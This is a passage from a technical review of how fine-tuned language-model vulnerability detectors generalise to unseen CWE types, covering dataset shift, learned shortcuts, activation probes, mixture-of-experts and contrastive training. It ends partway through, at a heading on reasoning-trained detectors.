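|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLens | 75.5% | 66.4% | 82.3% | 64.8% | 31.5% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.3% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 34.8% | 28.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.9% | 49.8% | 95.1% | 69.2% | 60.0% | 69.6% |

VulnLens lost 9.1 points of accuracy and 17.5 points of recall even though the test included no new vulnerability types. Given the sample sizes, the true loss of accuracy is probably between 4 and 15 points. The false-positive rate barely changed, so nearly all of the loss came from missed flaws. Someone who had tested VulnLens on new types in SecVulEval could easily have mistaken this loss for a failure to generalise to those types.

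The loss may not be due to training on PrimeVul either. DeepSeek and Gemini were not fine-tuned on PrimeVul for this test, yet their accuracy fell by 12.5 and 18.1 points. The simplest explanation is that SecVulEval is harder or has more wrong labels. PrimeVul's code may also have been in the two models' original training data, which could have raised their scores on it, though Zibaeirad and Vieira found no consistent benefit from such exposure in their kernel tests.

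The mix of types also changed somewhat. SecVulEval's sample has 25 vulnerable functions of each type, while the PrimeVul test has more functions of the common types. A detector that is weaker on the rarer types would score lower on SecVulEval for that reason alone. Trad and colleagues don't give VulnLens's results by type, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The 9-point figure may not apply to ordinary fine-tuned detectors, because VulnLens leaves its backbone unchanged and uses the descriptions from GPT-5.4. A version trained only on code scored 67.9% on PrimeVul, but the researchers tested only the full system on SecVulEval, so the results don't show whether the descriptions made the drop smaller.

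### A two-by-two test

To separate the two causes, an experimenter can train a detector on some types from one dataset and then test it on four sets of code. Here are invented results, showing recall at a false-positive rate of 5%:

| | Seen types | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, held-back samples | 80% | 50% |
| New dataset | 60% | 40% |

Switching from seen to unseen types lowered the score by 30 points in the original dataset and 20 in the new one. Changing the dataset lowered it by 20 points on seen types and 10 on unseen ones. Both changes together lowered it by 40 points, and someone who compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table could attribute that whole drop to new types. Because each change has a smaller effect once the other has been made, there is no single correct way to divide the 40 points, but averaging the two figures for each change gives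 25 points for the types and 15 for the data.

Three existing studies each compared only two of the table's four cells. Al Atiiq and colleagues compared the two in the top row, and Trad and colleagues compared the two in the left column. Chen and colleagues trained on C and tested on Java, comparing seen and unseen types in the bottom row.

One of the four combinations of dataset and group of types could just contain harder code. As with a single held-out type, comparing several detectors on the same samples solves this problem. This requires four detectors, each trained on the same amount of data from a different combination. For example, if the groups are buffer errors and use after free, and the test samples are buffer errors from the first dataset, the baseline is the detector trained on buffer errors from that dataset. Comparing it with the detector trained on use after free from the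 same dataset shows the effect of type, and comparing it with the one trained on buffer errors from the second dataset shows the effect of the data.

The second dataset has to contain different code from the first. Li and colleagues found that 71% of PrimeVul's pairs also appear in DiverseVul and 39% in BigVul, so researchers need to search carefully for copies before testing a detector across any two of these datasets. Both datasets should also follow the same labelling rule. Otherwise, the measured effect of "new data" will combine the effect of unfamiliar projects with the effect of a change in what counts as vulnerable.

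When recall is near 50%, such an experiment needs about 190 vulnerable samples per cell to measure the difference between two cells to within 10 points either way. The SecVulEval test had 250 vulnerable functions in total, enough for only one cell.

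## What do fine-tuned detectors learn instead of the flaw?

A detector could fail on a new vulnerability type for at least three reasons. It may have learned shortcuts, which are surface features that correlate with the label in its training data but aren't the flaw. Its training data may not have rewarded it for catching that type. Or its backbone may represent something useful about the flaw that its answers don't reflect. All three could be true of the same detector.

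### Vulnerable code and its own patch

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for shortcuts by varying only the safe code. They built two collections from the same set of about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions, drawn from three datasets. One collection adds 19,418 unrelated safe functions, and the other adds 19,418 patched versions of the vulnerable ones. They call the whole set of tests TrapEval.

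They used LoRA to fine-tune five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One version of each model gave only a verdict, and another wrote out its reasoning first. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in the training data, with access to the correct label and the developer's description of the fix.

The results below are for models trained with unrelated safe code. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate, in percent:

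| Model | Verdict only, unrelated safe code | Verdict only, patched code | With reasoning, unrelated safe code | With reasoning, patched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84 / 23 | 97 / 94 | 61 / 27 | 63 / 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 84 / 22 | 98 / 94 | 62 / 25 | 64 / 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 / 24 | 97 / 94 | 67 / 30 | 69 / 65 |
| DeepSeek-LLM 7B | 80 / 30 | 97 / 95 | 45 / 21 | 46 / 40 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84 / 25 | 97 / 95 | 56 / 25 | 59 / 54 |

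The verdict-only models could tell vulnerable functions from unrelated ones fairly well, with F1 scores of 78% to 84%, but they flagged nearly all of the patched code. Their F1 for telling vulnerable code from patched code was 72% to 73%, which a detector would get by flagging everything. Huang and colleagues call this failure the Semantic Trap. The model learns to recognise code that does the same kind of job as vulnerable code, whether or not the flaw is there.

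The 94% to 95% false-positive rates are probably inflated. Both collections contain the same vulnerable functions, so recall should be about the same on both tests, but it is 12 to 17 points higher on the test with patched code. This is most likely because the researchers split the two collections separately, so many vulnerable functions in one test set were in the other collection's training set. If a model had trained on 90% of the vulnerable functions in a test set and flagged 99% of those, its overall recall would be about 97%. A model that had memorised a vulnerable function would also tend to flag its nearly identical patch, which would raise the false-positive rate.

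Testing Qwen3 before and after fine-tuning on each collection avoids this problem, because the model could already write out its reasoning. Recall minus the false-positive rate rose from 7 to 34 points on the collection with unrelated safe code, but only from 3 to 6 points on the one with patched code. Fine-tuning taught the model a lot about which functions tend to be vulnerable, but very little about what a fix changes.

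Wrong labels can't fully explain such a small difference. If a code change had nothing to do with security, no detector could tell the two versions apart. But even if half the pairs were like that, a perfect detector would still score 50 points.

Written reasoning cut the false-positive rate on patched code by 30 to 55 percentage points, but it also cut recall by 28 to 51 points. Recall minus the false-positive rate was 3 to 6 points with reasoning and 2 to 3 points without it. So the models flagged both vulnerable and patched code less often and were hardly better at recognising a fix.

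The researchers had another language model, Qwen3.5-plus, sort the faulty reasoning into eight kinds of error. When Qwen2.5-Coder wrongly flagged patched code, 32% of the errors were about the order in which code runs, and 18% were false claims about library functions. Missed flaws had different causes, and 37% of DeepSeek-Coder's involved a misapplied definition of a vulnerability type. These figures depend on one model's classifications, and the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its verdict.

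### Edits that leave the flaw in place

Huang and colleagues also edited the test code without changing what it does, for example by renaming parameters, adding comments or inserting code that never runs. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the verdict-only models and by at most 1.1 points for those with written reasoning. A detector that responded only to the flaw would have scored the same. But the models kept most of their score, so names and comments can't have been the main thing they had learned.

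Training on edited code doesn't necessarily solve this. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six now-outdated models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder. On Devign, harmless edits to the test code lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average. Training on code with the same kind of edit recovered about two thirds of that loss, but training on code with a different kind of edit increased the loss to 3.2 points. The models had learned to ignore the kind of edit they were trained on without learning to recognize the flaw.

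Risse and Böhme also tested the models on pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. Accuracy was 63% to 69% on the standard Devign test but 29% to 53% on the pairs. A detector that gives both versions the same answer scores 50%. CodeBERT scored 29%, so it often labeled the patched function vulnerable and the vulnerable one safe.

Such a low score suggests that the patched functions differed systematically from the originals. Fixes usually add code, and *Mitigating fix reversal* found that a CodeBERT detector gives longer functions higher scores. Formatting could also have contributed, because Risse and Böhme extracted the patched versions themselves, while the vulnerable ones came from the existing dataset.

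### Counting local variables

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, compared fine-tuned models with a classifier that never processes the code itself. They presented the work in 2026 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. They reduced each function in PrimeVul to 23 simple measurements, such as the number of loops, pointer operations and local variables, and trained a set of conventional classifiers on those numbers:

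| Detector | F1 on PrimeVul |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 20.7% |
| 23 code metrics | 20.3% |
| PDBERT | 19.5% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 18.6% |
| LineVul | 18.5% |
| StarCoder2 | 17.1% |
| Random guessing | 4.4% |

The number of local variables alone gave more than 90% of the F1 that all 23 metrics achieved together.

Two detectors can get the same score in different ways, so the researchers tested whether the metrics gave the language models any new information. They added the metrics to the models' internal representations and retrained the final layers, which changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average. The metrics apparently contained nothing useful that the models didn't already have.

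Weissberg and colleagues also ran the models on earlier and later versions of the same functions. Changes in the metrics explained 42% of the variation in how UniXcoder's score changed, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul. They describe this as a causal effect, but a real edit changes what a function does as well as how many variables it has, so the change in behavior may account for part of the effect.

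For CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder2, with about 7 billion parameters each, the metrics explained almost nothing. The researchers suspect that these models used other simple features, because they should have scored better if they had analyzed the code more deeply. This is only a guess, and we can't infer much about current models from ones this old.

Shortcuts work better on some datasets than on others. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) describes a classifier that received only how often each word appeared in a function. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul and 62% on Devign, but only 11% on DiverseVul.

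A shortcut has to be tied to particular vulnerability types to cause a gap between seen and unseen types. One based on function length wouldn't necessarily do so, because long functions have more room for flaws of every kind. A detector that flags long functions will catch some flaws of types it never trained on, along with a lot of safe code.

### How a memory-copy shortcut causes a miss

The C function `memcpy` copies a given number of bytes from one place in memory to another. If the program doesn't check that number, the copy can run past the end of the destination, which is an out-of-bounds write. Calls to `memcpy` are therefore likely to be common in code with this flaw. Here is how a detector could come to rely on them, with invented numbers:

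1. The training set has 100 functions with out-of-bounds writes, 60 of which call `memcpy`, and 100 safe functions, 10 of which call it.
2. Of the 70 functions that call `memcpy`, 60 are vulnerable, so a detector that looks only for this call does best to give them a score of 60/70, or 0.86. The other 130 functions include 40 vulnerable ones, so they get 40/130, or 0.31.
3. These scores give an average loss of 0.54, compared with 0.69 for scoring everything 0.5. Training therefore reinforces the shortcut, although the detector never checks the number of bytes.
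4. On held-back samples from the same dataset, with a threshold of 0.5, the detector has a recall of about 60% and a false-positive rate of about 10%. It seems to have learned something about out-of-bounds writes.
5. A developer fixes one of the functions by adding a length check. The `memcpy` call is still there, so the score stays at 0.86 and the detector raises a false alarm.
6. The detector then gets a function that frees a block of memory and uses it again two lines later. It doesn't call `memcpy`, so it scores 0.31, and the detector misses the flaw.

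The same shortcut therefore causes the detector to raise false alarms on patched code and miss flaws of a new type. The detector could also appear to transfer successfully if the new type happened to involve `memcpy`, as an out-of-bounds read can. Lowering the threshold below 0.31 would catch the use-after-free flaw, but it would also flag every other function.

A real detector would combine many such features, but the results could be similar. Al Atiiq and colleagues trained a detector to specialize in out-of-bounds reads, and it flagged code with use-after-free flaws about as often as safe code. We would expect this if it relied on features that are equally common in both.

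Older evidence of shortcuts comes from VulDeePecker, a detector for buffer errors. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examines 39,757 code snippets from the detector's dataset, 26% of them vulnerable, and concludes that the detector relied on combinations of artefacts in that dataset.

The lines a detector flags may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) describes a function that calls `memcpy` twice without checking the length. The researchers' detector flagged both calls, which they took as a sign that it had recognized the missing check. A detector that flags every `memcpy` would have done the same. Running the researchers' detector on a version with the check added would help show whether it responds to the missing check or just to `memcpy`.

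Some flaws have no telltale call because they consist of something missing, such as a permission check. *DREA* (2026) describes tests of general-purpose models as agents, without fine-tuning for this task. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified both versions correctly in 69% of pairs for cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. On improper access control (CWE-284), no model got more than 20% of pairs right. When the models' reasoning failed, they often blamed insufficient input validation, whatever the actual flaw. Some types seem to have had only five to seven pairs, so the percentages are rough. But if models give this stock answer without fine-tuning, fine-tuning can't be the only cause of such errors.

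### Types with no training examples

Even a detector that used no shortcuts would have trouble learning about types of flaws that its training data doesn't contain. Kaniewski and colleagues compared the type labels in twelve datasets, including BigVul, PrimeVul and MegaVul, with the CWE catalogue. They found that 555 of the types MITRE allows people to assign to real vulnerabilities have no vulnerable samples in any of the twelve.

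Three of the ten CWE pillars have no types among the 25 most common in these datasets. They are incorrect comparisons, failures of protection mechanisms, and bad interactions between parts that each work correctly. Such flaws often depend on several components, so a single function may not contain all the evidence. Collecting more individual functions might not fill this gap.

The number 555 may overstate how much is missing. The twelve datasets don't include Juliet, which covers 118 types. Some of the missing types may be narrow variants of types the datasets cover. Others may be present under broad labels such as CWE-119.

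Including a vulnerability type in the training data doesn't by itself ensure that a detector learns to recognize it. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's kernel tests, fine-tuning mostly changed how readily the models classified code as vulnerable, even for types in the training labels.

### How the training loss treats rare types

Most types that do appear in a dataset have few examples. The usual training loss is an average over all samples, so each type counts in proportion to its share of the data:

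```
average loss = sum over types of
    (type's share of the samples) × (average loss on that type)
```

(Safe code enters the sum in the same way, as one more group.)

Suppose a training set has 10,000 samples, including 3,000 out-of-bounds writes and 10 flaws of some rare type. The detector gives the rare flaws a score of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3 each. If it learned to score them at 0.9, each loss would fall to 0.1, and the average loss over the whole set would fall by 2.2 × 10/10,000, or 0.0022. Lowering the loss on each out-of-bounds write by 0.01 would reduce the average by 0.003, so a tiny improvement on the common type does more to lower the average than learning to detect the rare one.

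Training doesn't penalize a detector for missing a vulnerability type that isn't in the training data. But safe code that resembles that type still affects training, and can lower the detector's scores for that kind of code.

One possible remedy is to give samples of rare types more weight in the loss. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, studied models that name the type of flaw a security fix addresses, which is a different task from detection. Six of the 113 types made up almost half of their 6,541 fixes. TreeVul, one of the best models at the time, correctly named the type for 88.5% of cross-site scripting fixes but only 11.1% of incorrect authorisation (CWE-863) fixes. The dataset has only about 85 incorrect authorisation fixes, so 11.1% could mean one correct answer out of nine.

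Zhou and colleagues tried two weighting methods that had raised accuracy on rare classes of images by 9% and 29%. Across their three software tasks, the gains were only 0.3% to 1.4%. Giving a large weight to a handful of examples may encourage a model to memorise them. Weighting can't help with an unseen type, because there are no samples to weight.

### What a probe can find in the activations

The backbone may have learned about a vulnerability type from its original training even if the fine-tuning data has no examples of it. Probes of its internal activations can check this. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (August 2026), Ivan Wiryadi trained probes on five models that had not been fine-tuned as detectors. The probes' training data was Python code with four types of flaw: path traversal (CWE-22), operating-system command injection (CWE-78),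 cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

The table shows how often each probe ranked the vulnerable version of real code above its patch, where guessing would give 50%. The last two columns cover unseen vulnerabilities whose fix changed only one function, and compare the probe with the best result from prompting the same model:

| Model | Seen types, 169 pairs | Unseen types, 234 pairs | Unseen, one function, 147 pairs | Best prompt, same 147 pairs |
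|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9% | 66.4% | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8% | 69.4% | 66.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5% | 61.6% | 60.8% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% | 56.2% |

The figures for prompting come from the probabilities that the models assigned to "yes" and "no". The models' written answers were the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs, which made it impossible to rank most pairs.

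Some of what the probes learned carried over to vulnerability types they had not seen. Guessing would score about 50%. On unseen types, the probes for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B kept about two thirds of their advantage over guessing, and those for three of the other models kept 80% or more. A detector built on one of these models could miss a new type even though the model's activations contain some relevant information.

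This evidence is limited. Wiryadi excluded vulnerabilities with any of the four training labels, but not those with closely related labels. General command injection (CWE-77), for example, could count as unseen even though it is the parent of CWE-78. In preliminary tests on types found mostly in C and C++, the probes did no better than guessing, and Wiryadi couldn't tell whether the language, the vulnerability type or the small sample was responsible. The probes' advantage over prompting was also modest, and when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the probe was significantly better for only one of the five models.

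*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on C, using eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters that were also not fine-tuned as detectors. The researchers averaged the activations for vulnerable code and for safe code, then subtracted the safe average from the vulnerable one to get a direction in the model's internal space that points from "safe" towards "vulnerable". In 87% to 88% of new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its patched version. When they calculated the direction from one family of vulnerability types and tested it on another, the average was still 83.9%, although it was lower for injection flaws.

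But a user usually has one version of the code, not a pair. With single functions, a probe scored a random vulnerable function above a random safe one only about 65% of the time. A probe can do well on pairs and less well on single functions if scores differ much more between functions than they do before and after a fix. Suppose one function scores 80 before its fix and 77 after it, and another scores 40 before and 37 after. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 60 flags both versions of the first function and neither version of the second.

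Melo and colleagues also trained probes to tell one vulnerability type from another, and these typically scored about 88% on the same kind of measure. The probes could therefore identify what kind of code a function contained much more easily than whether it was safe. That could help explain why fine-tuning leads so readily to the Semantic Trap, since the kind of code is easier to learn.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models represent flaws more clearly. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that probes were more accurate on larger models, but Melo and colleagues found almost no difference between their smaller and larger models.

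Probes can also learn shortcuts. Many fixes add an `if` statement regardless of the type of flaw, so a probe could rank pairs correctly by detecting the extra check. It would then seem to transfer between types without representing either flaw. The weaker results on injection would fit this explanation, because developers often fix those flaws by changing how a program passes data to a command instead of adding a check.

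Both sets of probe results come from models that had not been fine-tuned for detection, so they show what information a detector could start with but not what happens to it during fine-tuning. Probing the same model before and after fine-tuning, on a vulnerability type left out of the training data, would help show whether fine-tuning erases this information or the detector just doesn't use it.

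## Do broader data, separate experts or paired training help with rare and new types?

If a detector misses a vulnerability type because it learned shortcuts or had few examples, engineers can broaden its training data, divide the work among specialised models, or change the loss so that the model learns to distinguish vulnerable code from its fixed version. Researchers have raised scores with each of these methods. But none of the main tests deliberately withheld a whole vulnerability type from training, so there is no direct evidence that any of these methods works on unseen types.

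### Broader training data

Broader data can help just by including vulnerability types that were missing from earlier training sets. In *Data and Context Matter*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) introduced VulGate, which covers 180 types, compared with 91 in BigVul. It contains 236,663 C and C++ functions from 792 projects, about half of them vulnerable. They built it by cleaning and merging older datasets, including BigVul and PrimeVul, and adding newer flaws up to May 2025. They estimate that about 89% of its samples are "hard negatives", near-identical functions with opposite labels. For example, the flawed version might copy text with `strcpy`, which has no length limit, while the safe version uses `strncpy`, which limits how much is copied.

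The paper's headline result is a 6.8-point gain in recall on BigVul, but it comes from a comparison of models and input lengths:

| Detector | Input limit | Recall on BigVul | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 512 tokens | 86.0% | 97.0% |
| UniXcoder-Base-Nine | 512 tokens | 89.7% | 87.9% |
| UniXcoder-Base-Nine | 1,024 tokens | 92.8% | 96.7% |

UniXcoder-Base-Nine is UniXcoder with extra training on C, C++ and C#. Safdar and colleagues don't describe training on VulGate until a later experiment, so broader data probably contributed nothing to the 6.8 points.

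A high score on BigVul is also a poor guide to performance on other datasets. In *From Lab to Reality*, a LineVul detector trained on BigVul had the same 86% recall on BigVul, but it caught none of the flaws in Juliet, 1% of those in Devign and 8% of those in ICVul, another dataset of real security fixes.

Safdar and colleagues then tested CodeBERT and UniXcoder-Base-Nine on code that they had kept out of VulGate. Their precision figures imply these false-positive rates (FPR):

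| Test code | Vulnerable / safe | CodeBERT, recall | CodeBERT, FPR | UniXcoder, recall | UniXcoder, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2024–2025 | 78 / 1,805 | 82% | 1.6% | 64% | 0.2% |
| PrimeVul | 7,422 / 7,164 | 87% | 13% | 91% | 14% |
| Written by Claude | 150 / 150 | 10% | 9% | 50% | 4% |

The researchers present this as evidence that their detector generalises to unseen projects. But much of the test code probably came from projects already in the training data, because PrimeVul is one of VulGate's sources and Linux flaws are common in several of the others. The programs written by Claude differed most clearly from the training data, and UniXcoder missed half of their flaws.

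Even code from a new project can contain only familiar types. Safdar and colleagues withheld no types and gave no results by type.

They also didn't run a detector trained on narrower data on the same tests, so we can't tell from the results how much breadth helped. Instead, they point out that F1 was only 4 to 6 points lower on PrimeVul than on BigVul, whereas Ding and colleagues had found a drop of more than 40 points. But half of the functions in this PrimeVul test were vulnerable, compared with about 3% in the original dataset, which makes a high F1 much easier to reach. The test set also has more vulnerable functions than the 6,968 in all of PrimeVul, which is puzzling.

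Li and colleagues compared detectors trained on TitanVul with detectors trained on seven other datasets, using the same benchmark, but they didn't withhold any vulnerability type from training.

### A separate expert for each family of types

A detector for many types can neglect the rare ones because they contribute so little to the average loss. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *One-for-All Does Not Work!*, tried to avoid this with MoEVD, a mixture of experts built from CodeBERT models. They also built a version with UniXcoder. Here is how it works:

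1. The researchers sorted BigVul's 88 types into families using the top levels of the CWE tree. They merged the smallest families into one, which left 12.
2. They fine-tuned one expert per family to flag only that family's flaws. All other code counted as negative, including vulnerable code from other families.
3. They fine-tuned another model, the router, to predict which family a piece of vulnerable code belongs to. Its loss gives extra weight to rare families.
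4. For a new function, the router gives each family a probability, and the two experts with the highest probabilities each score the code.
5. MoEVD converts the two probabilities into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the experts' scores.

In the paper's example, the router gives two families probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, which become weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If the first expert scores the function at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, the final score is 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.2 = 0.60, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags it.

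This formula gives the second expert a lot of influence. Even if the router gives one family a probability of 1 and the other 0, the experts' weights are only 0.73 and 0.27. In the example above, if the second expert gave a score of 0, the first would have to give about 0.88 to flag the function.

Yang and colleagues compared MoEVD with an ordinary CodeBERT detector on the four most common type labels in BigVul and on the other 84:

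| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four common labels, CodeBERT | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Four common labels, MoEVD | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Other 84 labels, CodeBERT | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Other 84 labels, MoEVD | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The reported gain of at least 7.3% on rare types is a relative increase in F1 from 0.27 to 0.29, or about two points. F1 rose by 9.8% on the common labels, so the experts didn't help more with rare types than with common ones. "Rare" also overstates how uncommon the 84 labels are, since they account for 44% of the vulnerable functions and include out-of-bounds writes.

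Recall on the rarer types rose by ten points, but given these levels of precision, false alarms must have risen by roughly 40%. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the detectors at a fixed false-positive rate, so lowering CodeBERT's threshold might have produced some of this gain.

Differences in how researchers prepare a dataset can change results by far more than this gain. Yang and colleagues measured an overall F1 of 38% for CodeBERT on BigVul, while Safdar and colleagues reported 91% for the same backbone on nominally the same dataset.

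### What does the router do with a type that has no expert?

The router has no "none of these" option. Its 12 probabilities always add up to 1, so it sends every function to two experts, even if the function is safe or has a type of flaw that the router never trained on.

If the new type belongs to a family that has an expert, the router may pick the right one. For example, a family's expert trained on out-of-bounds reads but not writes could still catch some of the writes. The single-type specialists that Al Atiiq and colleagues trained also caught some vulnerabilities of types close to their own.

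If no expert covers the family, the router can only choose experts in other kinds of flaw. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, but they did measure recall when the router missed the right expert. The router's top two choices included the right expert for 63.8% of the vulnerable functions. Recall was 56% for those functions and 28% for the rest. They estimate that perfect routing would have raised MoEVD's overall F1 from 0.44 to 0.51.

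The 28% is only a rough guide to performance on unseen types. The wrongly chosen experts had trained with flaws of the same type labelled as negative examples, which would have taught them to reject such code. They would have had no such training on a truly unseen type, but learning to reject every other family's flaws could also make an expert more likely to reject unfamiliar flaws in general. When Yang and colleagues left the other families' flaws out of the experts' training data, overall F1 fell from 0.44 to 0.41, so including them helps on seen types even though it could hurt on unseen ones.

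Adding an expert for the new type would require labelled examples, so by then the type would no longer be unseen.

### Training on each flaw together with its fix

Ordinary training treats every function separately, so a detector can get a low loss without learning what a security fix changes. Contrastive training adds a penalty based on how similar the model's internal representations of two functions are. *PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) used this method to fine-tune CodeBERT on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from the Linux kernel.

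PatchCon turns each function into a list of numbers, or vector, and compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training pulls two vulnerable functions together, and likewise two safe ones. It pushes a vulnerable function away from a randomly chosen safe function, and pushes it away from its own patched version with twice the weight. The penalty for a pair that should be far apart is:

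```
penalty = weight × log(1 + exp((similarity − margin) / temperature))
```

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the vectors for `read_item` and its repaired version have a similarity of 0.95. With PatchCon's temperature of 0.07 and weight of 2, the penalty is about 12.9. If training lowers the similarity to 0.40, the penalty falls to about 0.4. To lower the similarity, the model has to respond to something that differs between the two versions, such as the added check `i >= 0`. The `memcpy` shortcut wouldn't help, because the call is usually in both versions.

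PatchCon adds this contrastive loss, multiplied by 0.01, to the usual yes-or-no loss. Neither loss uses the CWE type, so training pulls the representations of a buffer overflow and a race condition together just because both are vulnerable. That could help a detector learn something common to many types, but it could also teach a shortcut, such as treating code with fewer checks as vulnerable.

Kaniewski and colleagues describe a different contrastive method that brings related CWE types closer together. A rare type might then benefit from examples of related types, but a type missing from the training data would have no examples to place near them.

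Lu and colleagues tested PatchCon on 432 pairs held back from their main dataset, PairVul-Linux. Ordinary CodeBERT classified both functions correctly in 4.9% of pairs, and PatchCon did so in 32.6%. Most of that gain came from feeding CodeBERT the functions in pairs and letting it process up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512, which together raised the score to 23.8%. Adding the contrastive loss raised it to 27.1%, and doubling the weight on vulnerable–patched pairs raised it to 32.6%. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

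How common a type was in training didn't predict how well PatchCon did on it. PatchCon got 23.1% of use-after-free pairs right, although this was the most common type, with 514 training pairs. It got 58.3% right for CWE-264, a broad label for permission problems, which had only 92 training pairs. The comparison covered only the 12 most common types, so it doesn't show how PatchCon performs on very rare ones.

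### Flaws published after the training data

The newest flaw in PairVul-Linux dates from January 2024. To test PatchCon on later flaws, Lu and colleagues used 111 pairs from VentiVul, a dataset introduced in *From Lab to Reality*. The pairs come from 96 Linux CVEs published in May 2025. SCL-CVD and DELTA are two earlier contrastive methods that the researchers retrained for comparison:

| Detector | Both correct | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Reversed |
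|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0 | 111 | 0 | 0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0 | 111 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeBERT | 5 | 95 | 9 | 2 |
| SCL-CVD | 15 | 48 | 45 | 3 |
| DELTA | 14 | 54 | 41 | 2 |
| PatchCon | 18 | 48 | 33 | 12 |

The ordinary fine-tuned encoders had high recall only because they flagged nearly everything. Lu and colleagues report that PatchCon got the most pairs right, 18 out of 111 (16.2%).

But PatchCon also got 12 pairs backwards. Subtracting these from its 18 correct pairs leaves a net score of 6, compared with 12 each for SCL-CVD and DELTA. A detector that couldn't tell flaws from fixes would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 more than a third of the time. For splits as uneven as those of the other two methods, the chance is below 1%. So the contrastive methods as a group did better than the ordinary encoders, but this test doesn't show that PatchCon's extra weighting improved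 on its predecessors.

The CVEs were new, but many of their vulnerability types probably weren't. PairVul-Linux covers 95 types, and Lu and colleagues don't say whether any of VentiVul's types were missing from it. The number of types in VentiVul is also unclear, since Lu and colleagues count 20 in the original 116 Linux pairs, while *From Lab to Reality* gives 27.

Lu and colleagues also didn't test PatchCon on ordinary safe functions. It flagged 60 of the 111 patched functions, but its false-positive rate on a whole codebase could be quite different. VentiVul, which includes thousands of other functions from the same Linux files, could help measure this.

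### Is there any evidence on held-out types?

Ievtushenko and colleagues came closest to testing paired training on new vulnerability types in October 2026. They collected 8,065 vulnerable–patched pairs, all involving memory or resource flaws, grouped the fixes within each CWE type by the text of the changed lines, and withheld some groups from training. A CodeBERT detector trained with a contrastive loss classified both versions correctly in 39.5% of pairs with a familiar kind of fix, but in only 22.5% of pairs with a new kind. The figure was 19.8% for later CVEs and 18.9% for unseen projects.

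This is evidence of a gap within known types, because the detector had trained on other examples of each one. The test was also easier than scanning real code in one respect, because for long functions the researchers gave the detector only the lines changed by the fix and up to eight lines around them. The detector couldn't have located those lines without the fix.

The contrastive loss itself raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 60.5% to 61.4%, and it also raised the false-positive rate on patched code from 39.5% to 41.9%. The researchers didn't report how the model did on the new kinds of fix without this loss, so we can't tell whether the loss narrowed the gap.

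Testing the three remedies on unseen types would take three different comparisons, all at a fixed false-positive rate:

- **Broader data:** Train one detector on a few types and another on many, with the same number of samples and the same mix of projects. Test both on a family of types that neither trained on.
- **Separate experts:** Remove a family from the training data of both the router and the experts. Compare the result with a single detector trained on the same reduced data, and record where the router sends the unfamiliar flaws.
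- **Paired training:** Remove both the vulnerable and patched versions of a family's code. Train the same encoder with and without the contrastive loss, then compare the number of correct pairs minus the number of reversed ones.

Existing data would be enough for the third experiment. PairVul-Linux has 592 use-after-free pairs across its training and test portions, more than five times the number of pairs in the VentiVul test. An experimenter could withhold all of them, along with closely related types such as double free, and still have thousands of pairs for training.

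## Does training a model to reason carry over to new types?

Most fine-tuned detectors learn to output a label, but researchers can instead train a model to write out an analysis of the code before it gives a verdict. In a test on vulnerability types left out of the training data, a model trained this way did about as well as it did on the full test set, while a version trained on labels alone did much worse. But the test was small, and the reasoning model did badly on another team's data.

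For `read_item`, such an analysis might be that the caller controls `i` and the check rejects only values of `count` or more, so a negative `i` reaches `items[i]`. The hope is that steps like these carry over to other types. Working out which values an index can take helps detect out-of-bounds writes as well as reads, and tracing where a value came from also helps detect SQL injection.

Researchers train models to reason in two main ways. In imitation, a stronger "teacher" model writes analyses, researchers discard the bad ones, and a smaller model learns to predict the remaining ones token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several analyses of the same code, each gets a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring analyses more likely.

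### VulnLLM-R on held-out types

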